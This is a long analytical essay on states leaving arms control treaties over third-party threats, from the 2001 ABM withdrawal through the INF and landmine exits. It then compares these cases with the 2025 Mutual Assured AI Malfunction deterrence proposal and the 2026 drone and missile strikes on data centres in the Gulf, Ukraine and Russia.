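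It is easier to show that the Bush administration sincerely feared the threat than to prove that the threat was real. The administration had said since May 2001 that it feared a few missiles from small states, and it later built interceptors in Alaska, where they were well placed to meet missiles from North Korea. Both facts suggest that the stated fear was not a pretext. Many officials had also wanted to be rid of the treaty's limits in general since before September 2001, but they could have wanted this and still believed in the threat.

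The other conditions are harder to satisfy if an outsider applies them. Four developments could have served as the "extraordinary events":

| Development | A dated event? | Did it concern long-range missiles? | Had it endangered supreme interests by December 2001? | Was it in the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's Taepodong-1 launch, August 1998 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: it probably could not carry an early nuclear weapon | Not by name |
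| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, by allusion |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction since 1972 | No | Only in part | Arguably | Yes |
| Work on long-range missiles in several states | No | Yes | Only on the strength of forecasts | Yes |

None of the four clearly meets every condition. The administration's case depended on combining the drama and danger of the attacks with the missile programmes' link to the treaty.

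Whether a gradual trend can be an "event" is the most disputed of these points. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, addressed it when discussing North Korea's exit from the NPT. In a passage quoted by Joyner, he argued that the events must be sudden, and that a state cannot rely on conditions that already existed when it joined. The American notice largely meets the second requirement, because most of the missile programmes it cited began after 1972. The suddenness requirement is harder to meet, since the administration was describing a development under way for almost 30 years.

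The United States had also reaffirmed the treaty during that development. In the spring of 2000 it joined the other members of the NPT in a unanimous call for "the preservation and strengthening" of the ABM Treaty, according to an insider's account in the Arms Control Association's *The Demise of the ABM Treaty*. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin acknowledged the growing missile danger and reaffirmed the treaty in the same statement. By December 2001 the United States had a new president, and terrorists had attacked it without using a missile.

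A defender of the notice can reply that a slow danger may become intolerable without any single dramatic event, and that a government that waits for such an event may wait until it is attacked. Article XV does not require the events to be sudden. The clause derives from the 1963 test ban, whose Russian text uses the word "circumstances", which easily describes a trend. The best reading is probably that a trend can qualify if the departing state explains why it became intolerable when it did. The administration offered 11 September as that explanation, which is a weak one for leaving a treaty about missile defence.

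An attack that a government merely fears is not an event under the clause, which is in the past tense and so requires something to have already happened. But to jeopardize an interest is to put it at risk, which can happen long before anyone is harmed, so a missile test that makes an attack more likely can count as an event. A programme that might lead to a test is a borderline case, and most of the programmes mentioned in the 2001 notice were of that kind.

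Penney, who wrote her main argument shortly before the notice, thought the administration could make a valid good-faith case for leaving based on the new threats, and that any reviewer should defer heavily to the departing state. She thought the end of the Cold War might have justified leaving in the early 1990s, but that a new administration could not invoke it ten years later, after two presidents had chosen to keep the treaty.

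Washington had argued for an objective standard when Moscow was the one considering an exit. When the two governments signed START I in 1991, the Soviet Union declared that the new treaty could be viable only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). The United States rejected this in a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It said that only truly extraordinary events could justify leaving START I, and called the Soviet idea that a US exit from the ABM Treaty might qualify "without legal or military foundation". On the self-judging reading, Moscow was entitled to decide whether it qualified. Russia did not leave START I over the US withdrawal, and the treaty ran its full term.

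Putin publicly doubted that terrorists or hostile small states would ever have strategic missiles, so Joyner overstates the political agreement when he says that no state, including Russia, questioned the validity of the American reasons. He is right about the law, since Russia never claimed that the withdrawal was invalid, and Putin had acknowledged, three months before the notice, that the United States had the right to withdraw. Joyner also writes, quoting Bush's speech, that the administration cited no specific events. The diplomatic note did describe events, although it named no state and gave no dates.

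### Grounds that Washington did not use

Some of the treaty's opponents thought it had ended with the Soviet Union in December 1991, leaving nothing to withdraw from. A state that takes over a treaty must be able to carry it out, and the Heritage Foundation's *Recognizing the Obvious, Bush Should Declare The ABM Treaty Dead* argued that Russia could not. The main Soviet test site for interceptors was now in Kazakhstan, and two missile-tracking radars were in Latvia. Two lawyers, Douglas Feith and George Miron, also concluded that the treaty had ended. Both appeared at a Senate hearing in May 1999, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Legal Status of the ABM Treaty* (1999). Miron (2002), *Did the ABM Treaty of 1972 Remain in Force*, discusses the question for more than 150 pages.

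Clinton had given these critics an argument. In November 1997 he told a congressman that the treaty's status was "unsettled", and in a later letter he named Russia as the treaty partner. The Heritage Foundation's *President Clinton's Contradictory Policy on the ABM Treaty* argued that he could not announce an agreement that nobody had negotiated.

The case that the treaty did not lapse is stronger. Most governments treated Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union within smaller borders, and it kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council. Yeltsin declared that Russia would honour Soviet arms control agreements, and in 1992 James Baker, then US secretary of state, said that the United States remained committed to the ABM Treaty. The loss of facilities also proves little, because the treaty consisted mainly of prohibitions, and Russia could refrain from building a national missile defence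 without a test range in Kazakhstan.

International law also allows a party to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a party can use this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. In a 1973 case about fishing limits, cited by Penney, the International Court of Justice said that the change must have made performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The court rejected Iceland's claim that this had happened.

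The United States could have argued that hostility between the two superpowers was an essential basis of the treaty and had disappeared. It would have had more trouble with the other conditions. The obligation not to defend the national territory was the same in 2001 as in 1972, though it had become less welcome. And the negotiators could foresee missiles in the hands of third countries, since the United States had announced a defence against China in 1967. Article 62 also requires a procedure that Article XV does not. A state that invokes it must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months, and if one of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

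In November 2001 government lawyers were examining a third possibility, suspending part of the treaty. Delahunty (2001) concluded in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, a Justice Department memorandum, that the president could suspend the articles that blocked the development and testing of missile defences, with or without Russia's agreement and without asking the Senate. The treaty would have stayed formally in force, and a later president could have revived the suspended articles. The memorandum is dated 15 November, the week of Bush's meetings with Putin, when Powell still hoped to keep the treaty.

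But Delahunty was writing about the American constitution. He acknowledged that a suspension might break international law and expose the United States to penalties from its treaty partner. Without Russian consent, Washington would have been disregarding a treaty that it still claimed to belong to. In a footnote, he also took seriously the argument that the treaty had lapsed. He added that if it had survived, its only parties for the moment were the United States and Russia, because the 1997 memorandum on the successor states had never taken effect. The administration still sent its notice to all four states, which protected it if he was wrong.

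Bush's officials have not published a full explanation of why they preferred Article XV, but it had clear advantages. An exit clause takes priority in practice; Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) notes that the Vienna Convention's exit rules are for cases where the parties have not written their own. Article XV needed no Russian consent and left no dispute about whether the United States was in breach during the last six months. The lapse argument would have implied that American governments had spent ten years observing a treaty that did not exist, and it might have raised doubts about other Soviet agreements that Washington wanted Russia to honour. But using Article XV meant the administration had to declare its supreme interests in jeopardy, which none of the other routes required in those words.

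### Kucinich v. Bush

The only court case about the withdrawal concerned whether the president could withdraw without Congress. On 11 June 2002, two days before the treaty ended, Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat from Ohio, and other members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, Powell and Rumsfeld in the federal district court in Washington. The court counted 32 plaintiffs, but the Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the case for them, gives 31 in *CCR Files Lawsuit Challenging Withdrawal from Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

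The plaintiffs relied on the clause of the US constitution that makes treaties, like acts of Congress, the "supreme law of the land". They argued that because a president cannot repeal a statute alone, he could not end a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The administration answered that the constitution gives the president control of foreign relations and that 200 years of practice supported him. It also argued that the court should not hear the case.

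Judge John Bates agreed with the last argument and dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on 30 December 2002. He found first that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs before an American court will hear a case. The Supreme Court had held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a loss of legislative power falls on all members of Congress equally and so is not a personal injury to any of them, and Bates thought the same was true in the ABM case.

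Bates also pointed to a House vote on 6 June 2002. Kucinich had offered a resolution that the president should seek Congress's approval for the withdrawal. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against the ruling. In Bates's view the plaintiffs had simply lost a vote. They could still try to persuade Congress to refuse money for missile defences, forbid them by law or reject the president's nominees. Neither chamber, as a body, had authorised the suit or objected to the withdrawal.

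Bates held that even plaintiffs with standing would have failed, because ending a treaty is a "political question" that the constitution leaves to the president and Congress. He relied mainly on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a suit that members of Congress brought after President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered that case dismissed in 1979, but only four of the nine justices based their decision on the political question doctrine. Justice Lewis Powell thought the dispute was not ready for a court, because Congress had not yet confronted the president. Bates acknowledged that no single reason had won a majority and that the case set no clearly binding rule, but he found the four justices' opinion persuasive.

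The plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal, according to the Arms Control Association (2003), and the question they raised is still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) concluded that Bush had ended the treaty in accordance with its terms, but that no court had settled what part Congress must play in ending a treaty.

If Kucinich had won, Congress would have had a say in the exit. The Senate or both houses, instead of the president, would have decided whether missiles in small states were an extraordinary event, and no judge would have had to rule on it. Congress had raised spending on missile defence by almost half in the month the president gave notice.

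### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The withdrawal clause in Article XV was common. The Congressional Research Service lists similar ones in the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. According to Penney, only North Korea had invoked such a clause before the American notice of 2001.

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which obliged it not to build nuclear weapons. It cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise, which it called a nuclear threat, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's demand for access to military sites. After talks with the United States it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension, as SIPRI records. It claimed that it was out of the treaty almost at once because it had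 already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993.

North Korea formally cited American hostility and unfair treatment by the inspectors as its grounds for leaving the NPT. The American threat was not an outside one in the sense of the ABM notice, because the United States belongs to the NPT. North Korea's political reason was almost certainly that it wanted nuclear weapons, and it tested one in October 2006.

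George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who had helped to negotiate the NPT, thought North Korea gave inadequate reasons for withdrawal in both 1993 and 2003. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada, whose analysis Joyner adopts, thought the withdrawal nevertheless took effect, on 10 April 2003. Asada compared a faulty notice to a state's failure to report an act of self-defence to the UN Security Council, which breaches procedure but does not turn self-defence into aggression. If he is right, a state that gives poor reasons, or gives them in the wrong way, has still left the treaty.

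Joyner also applied the ABM precedent to Iran. Iranian officials were complaining that the NPT brought their country few benefits, and one had written that Iran might have to reconsider its membership. Joyner argued that Iran could give reasons at least as compelling, and as closely related to the clause, as those the United States had given for leaving the ABM Treaty. Sergei Ivanov had warned in December 2001 that other countries might follow the American example. No government is known to have left a treaty because of that example, though lawyers can now cite it.

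### Missiles and tanks outside the treaties, 2007 to 2019

Russia took up the argument about outsiders in 2007. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, Putin attacked the planned missile defence in Europe and complained that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had such missiles, while only Russia and the United States had to do without them. He did not mention China, which had more than any of them. In October, Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the treaty, but none did.

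Russia never gave notice of withdrawal under the INF Treaty. American intelligence later concluded that it had probably begun developing a forbidden cruise missile in the mid-2000s, before Putin made his complaint, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused it of a violation. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the permitted range. If the Americans were right, Russia responded to its neighbours' missiles, and perhaps NATO's, by breaking the treaty in secret instead of withdrawing, which let it have the weapon while the United States still observed the limits.

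In December 2007 Russia did openly stop applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. One of its grounds was that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO but not the treaty, which therefore did not limit the forces NATO might station there. Russia also complained about countries that were parties, including their refusal to ratify an updated version. The treaty allowed parties to withdraw but had no provision for a suspension of this kind. Russia withdrew in 2023, after it had invaded Ukraine.

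The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. *Nuclear Arms Control Coming Back from Oblivion Again* (2020) describes Trump's decision, announced in October 2018, as following years of Russian violations. Those violations were also the formal ground for leaving. Washington declared Russia in material breach, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and gave six months' notice, stating that the Russian missile had jeopardized US supreme interests. Its NATO allies supported the finding of breach.

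China was the other reason the United States left the INF Treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's land-based force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Trump cited both China and Russia when he announced his decision. The United States tested a missile with a previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, from which they could reach southern China.

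Washington could have cited China in its formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Chinese missiles fit an exit clause better than the missile programmes of 2001 did, because China was doing what the treaty forbade its parties to do. They would also have met the stricter American draft clause of July 1963, which covered acts by "any other state". But a Russian breach was a stronger legal ground, since a party may respond to a material breach whatever the exit clause says. Citing the breach also put the blame on Moscow, and European governments were willing to blame Moscow too. A third country can therefore be a large part of the reason for a withdrawal and hardly appear in the formal documents.

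According to a footnote in *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the United States has withdrawn from only two nuclear arms control treaties with Moscow, the ABM and INF treaties, and the others, apart from New START, had expired or never taken effect. New START has since expired too. The administration's reference to China in 2026 did not have to take any particular legal form, because a government that lets a treaty expire does not have to give reasons.

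### The landmine ban

The clearest recent cases of states leaving a treaty because of an outsider involve the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined it and has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Lithuania had already left the separate convention banning cluster munitions in March 2025, for similar reasons.

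In this case, the governments' formal and political grounds were the same. The convention makes this easy because a departing state must explain its reasons in full but does not have to claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. These governments could probably have met that stricter test. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a specific event they could cite, Russian troops used the banned weapon there, and small countries next to Russia had good reason to fear for their survival.

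These exits also did less harm to the remaining parties than the American one did to Russia. No member of the Ottawa Convention had relied on Finland's lack of mines for its own safety. Humanitarian organisations objected strongly because civilians may step on the mines and because the exits weaken the general rule against using them. Under the ABM Treaty, each party's restraint protected the other's ability to retaliate, so a defence against a third country also reduced that protection for the treaty partner.

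Ukraine also tried to leave, but if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In 2025 Ukraine therefore declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension.

### The cases compared

| Treaty | Year | Who acted | Outsider cited | Formal ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 2001 | United States | Unnamed states and armed groups | The same | Treaty ended in 2002; Russia gave up START II |
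| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2003 | North Korea | None; the United States is a party | American hostility and inspections | Nuclear test in 2006 |
| INF | 2007 | Russia | Six Asian and Middle Eastern states | None; Russia gave no notice | Russia stayed in and, by American accounts, broke the treaty |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 2007 | Russia | The Baltic states | These and several complaints about parties | Russia suspended it, then left in 2023 |
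| INF | 2019 | United States | China | Russian breach | Treaty ended; the United States built new missiles |
| Landmine ban | 2025 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Russia | The same | Five states left; the convention continues |

No other party or court stopped any state that gave notice. The only obstacle that had any effect was the Ottawa Convention's rule about states at war, which depends on a fact that other governments can check. Conditions that depend on the departing state's own judgement, such as supreme interests, required governments to make a written statement and wait, but did not prevent any state from leaving.

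The threat cited for leaving the ABM Treaty was less closely connected to the treaty's subject than the threats cited in any of the later exits. The small states cited in 2001 were building missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not regulate. China had missiles that the INF Treaty would have forbidden, and Russia lays mines that the Ottawa Convention forbids, so the states leaving those agreements wanted a weapon that the outsider already had.

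Six cases are too few to show how often the argument from outsiders leads to an exit. They come mostly from two countries, and the list leaves out governments that faced a dangerous outsider and stayed. The parties to the test ban stayed when China tested its bomb in 1964. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to keep to the landmine ban. South Korea and Japan have remained in the NPT although North Korea left it and now has dozens of warheads. The cases also cannot show the outsider's influence apart from other motives, since most of the states that left also had a quarrel with a treaty partner or wanted the forbidden weapon for other reasons.

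## 2025 to 2026: proposals to leave AI data centres exposed, and who else threatens them

The ABM Treaty left both countries' cities open to attack so that neither government could hope to escape retaliation. In March 2025 three Americans proposed that the great powers also leave open to attack the data centres where companies develop advanced artificial intelligence. No government appears to have agreed to this. Within a year of the proposal, Iranian drones had damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf, and by October 2026 Russia and Ukraine had each struck data centres on the other's territory. A state that wanted to cite third-party threats as a reason for protecting its data centres could point to attacks that had already happened, whereas the United States in 2001 relied largely on forecasts.

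### Why a few sites matter so much

Companies train a large AI model by passing large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. Specialists call these chips, and the data centres that house them, "compute". The chips exchange results constantly during training, so companies prefer to put them close together, and some sites are now very large. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, planned for 26 square kilometres and 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five big nuclear reactors. The first fifth, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with American partners that include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

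The data centres that train a country's best AI models are hard to hide and slow to replace. If a country has only two or three of them, an attacker could destroy a large part of its AI capability with a few strikes, as a few strikes could destroy many warheads if each missile carried ten.

### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence built on this weakness. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

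Their argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could speed up all of its military research and might find a weapon that freed it from nuclear deterrence, such as a missile defence good enough to remove an adversary's ability to strike back. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

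They conclude from this that rivals would try to disable a threatening project before it was finished, starting with espionage and covert sabotage and, if these failed, moving on to open cyberattacks and possibly military strikes. The authors think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

They also argue that the target could do little to protect itself. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would be hard to cool and almost impossible to enlarge if the state later needed ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could interfere during the years of construction or threaten something else the state valued.

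If this is right, a government that bids for AI dominance must expect to lose its investment, so it has less reason to try. The authors call this the default situation because it requires no treaty, only that governments recognise it.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival succeeds. In 2025 Hendrycks compared this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

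### Measures to keep it stable

The authors did not expect the standoff to look after itself, so they proposed several ways to make it safer.

- **Agreed steps.** Governments would tell one another how they would escalate from espionage to sabotage and beyond, so that nobody mistook a limited act for the start of a war.
- **Remote sites.** States would build large AI data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, to keep civilians out of danger.
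- **Transparency.** States would allow inspections that showed which data centres were developing dangerous new systems and which were only running everyday services. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets.
- **Chip controls.** Governments would stop smugglers from supplying advanced chips to hostile regimes and extremists, whom a threat of sabotage might not deter.

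They also wanted companies to protect their trained models from theft by terrorists and other "rogue actors". This is in tension with the rest of the plan, because better security against terrorists also hinders the espionage that a rival government needs to know when to act. A partial answer is that a major power's intelligence services are far more capable than a terrorist group, so a company could aim for security that stopped terrorists but not those services. The Clinton administration similarly claimed in 2000 that 100 interceptors could stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

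### The critics and the replies

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected to the proposal, as did the analysts Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney, David Abecassis and Jason Ross Arnold. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarised and answered these objections in September 2025. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.

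Wildeford and Delaney doubted the premise that one state could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state might pull away quickly once its AI systems could do AI research without human help, a process they call intelligence recursion. They pointed out that most leading companies were planning for it. Those plans show what the companies want and expect, but they are weaker evidence that the process would work as fast as the companies hope.

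Arnold argued that states cannot observe each other's AI development well and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Rehman and his colleagues feared that a government with poor intelligence would attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that both dangers were real but said that any race for superintelligence would create them, with or without MAIM. They have a point, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has not. Inspections would help, but only if the suspected state admitted the inspectors.

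Another complaint was that the thresholds were unclear. A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it, and Abecassis thought that AI research might go from automated to superintelligent within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would allow earlier and safer thresholds. They also argued that a threshold need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by bringing down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a nationwide power cut is obvious, while a rival may not notice a company automating its research, which may happen gradually.

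The objection most relevant to hardening comes from Rehman and his colleagues, who wrote that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. If so, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $100 billion, that success would be worth $1 trillion to the state, and that only sabotage could prevent it. Going ahead then pays on average if the chance of successful sabotage is below 90%. If the rival would also do $1 trillion of other damage when it sabotaged the project, going ahead pays only if the chance is below 45%. A threat against the project alone therefore deters only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. Even limited hardening, enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage from 95% to 80%, would make the project worthwhile again. Governments do not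 decide such things as investors would, and one that feared losing control of its own system would value success less.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They think MAIM would still help, because the state would have to divert money from research to protection, and because threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. They do not believe that, in practice, a state would keep racing whatever the consequences if it faced the response they describe.

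Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame, which would weaken nuclear-style deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive", and the reply was that the description fits the bid for dominance, while the sabotage is self-defence. In a real dispute, each side would probably call the other's actions coercive and its own self-defence.

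The two authors' theory accounts for a state burying or fortifying its data centres. If the state did so while refusing inspections and talks, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider stronger measures. A government that fortified its data centres against a third country would have to persuade its rival that this was the real reason.

### Has anyone agreed not to harden?

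Hendrycks and colleagues make the clearest proposal for such an agreement, in a single sentence. They recall how the superpowers protected their mutual vulnerability in the ABM Treaty and warn that even rumours of hardening could cause alarm. They then write, "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady."

This helps explain why they want an agreement against hardening even though they consider it impractical. If hardening could never work, a ban would require little sacrifice and would give each government a reason to dismiss rumours about the other. A ban would matter much more if hardening turned out to be feasible. The United States faced a similar question in 1972, when it accepted limits on a defence it doubted would work well.

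The sentence does not define a fortification or say who would take part, how anyone would check compliance, or how a party could leave. It also makes no exception for protection against outsiders. The paper's proposals for inspections cover concealment separately. "Formal understandings" could also mean something less than a treaty.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja put the idea more cautiously, advising states to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". Under this wording, a fence or a roof that could resist a small drone would presumably be acceptable, but a bunker under a mountain might not be. The limit then depends on how a rival sees the work, which an honest government could misjudge. Hendrycks and Khoja added that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

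No government appears to have taken up either version. Today's data centres are exposed because companies built them cheaply and quickly to serve customers, and nobody has promised to keep them that way. Any such agreement, and any withdrawal from it, is therefore hypothetical, but the threats a government might cite for leaving are real.

### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, days into the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing company. AWS said in a statement quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that two sites in the Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight fires caused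 further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others can take over. The attack put two of the three Emirati zones out of service at once, and banks, a payments company and a delivery platform reported disruptions. In Bahrain the damage first affected one zone, but when a second failed in April, the whole region went offline.

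AWS said in the first days that recovery in the Emirates was making progress, but six months later it gave up on part of that recovery. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes the company's updates of 15 September, which said that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone). Most customers had already moved their data elsewhere. The company had designed its network for accidents, which seldom strike several separate sites in the same weeks, as an enemy can choose to do.

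Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run its missile programme, said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS handled American military work there. AWS would not comment. An American contractor told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive data on US soil, though some contractors' data might have been affected. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS has not confirmed a July strike in its public accounts of the damage, and its Bahrain region had already been offline since April.

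These were ordinary commercial data centres, used for banking and websites as much as for AI. But in April Iran's armed forces also threatened an AI site by name, releasing a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target. They included a map of what they said was its location, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

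An American official could cite these attacks more easily than the missile forecasts of 2001, because the attacks happened, the operator confirmed them, and the attacker explained its purpose. But they reached only sites near Iran. Iran's drones and missiles cannot reach the United States, where American companies have most of their largest data centres. Iran was also retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, so Washington's own actions were partly responsible for the danger to the Gulf sites.

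### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine produced more cases that autumn. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian internet company. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Scientific American* that only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

On 8 October a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at a data centre owned by the Russian technology company Yandex in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. According to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), the attack injured nobody but halted all work at the site. Ukraine struck five Russian data centres that month, three of them Yandex's, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026). One of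 the five was the country's largest, in Balakovo. Its owner, the state-controlled bank Sberbank, confirmed the attack and said its services were running normally.

KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's plans to develop AI. If so, they are closer to MAIM-style sabotage than the Iranian attacks were, since they damaged a country's capacity to build AI. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war that Russia had started, and Russia was not close to superintelligence. The strikes show that a smaller state can reach a nearby power's data centres, but they provide little evidence about whether the threat of such strikes would restrain a government's AI programme in peacetime.

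Doug Madory, an analyst at the network security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which destructive drone strikes on data centres became commonplace.

### Sabotage and terrorism

Western officials use the name Volt Typhoon for a group of Chinese state hackers. In an advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI judged that such hackers were gaining positions inside the networks of US critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article by a veteran of policing and national security, cites this advisory alongside the strikes on Yandex.

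The warning is about infrastructure in general, and about China, which would be the likeliest partner in any American agreement on AI data centres. Washington could not easily call China a third party to such an agreement. Under MAIM, rivals are meant to be able to disrupt each other's AI projects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes terrorists mainly as people who might steal or misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons. States carried out the strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. But the distinction between states and terrorists is partly a matter of labels. The United States has listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation since 2019, so an American official could call the attack in Bahrain both terrorism and an act of war.

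### What governments and companies have done

Before 2026 most data centre operators protected their sites against intruders with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, and they also had backup power. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards deal with restricting physical access. Such restrictions do not stop drones or missiles, and the buildings are large, expensive and immobile.

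The Emirates began to review their plans soon after the attacks in March. Six people told Reuters anonymously in September that the government was revising its plans for the campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of them said that it would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. The first gigawatt would go ahead at the existing site with extra protection. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and north-east. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. G42 said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. Daniel Benaim, a former American official for the region, called changes to harden critical infrastructure "vitally necessary".

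Russia has been more open about its intentions. In late August Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including against drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the rules were already affecting data centres that serve government agencies and banks. Much of the country's data centre capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, which Ukrainian drones increasingly threaten.

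The digital development ministry followed in October with recommendations for data centre operators. According to Kommersant, the ministry sorts important sites into three classes. The first, strategic sites, are those where damage would interrupt the work of the state for an hour or more. Sites in the second class support a region or an industry, and those in the third serve a single company. The ministry wants new strategic sites built underground or in bunkers, and existing ones made harder to spot from the air. It also proposes a joint centre to connect operators with the emergency services, police and military.

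| Type of protection | United Arab Emirates, under discussion | Russia, ministry recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | Several sites instead of one campus | None reported |
| Going underground | Some buildings; sensitive data inside mountains | New strategic sites |
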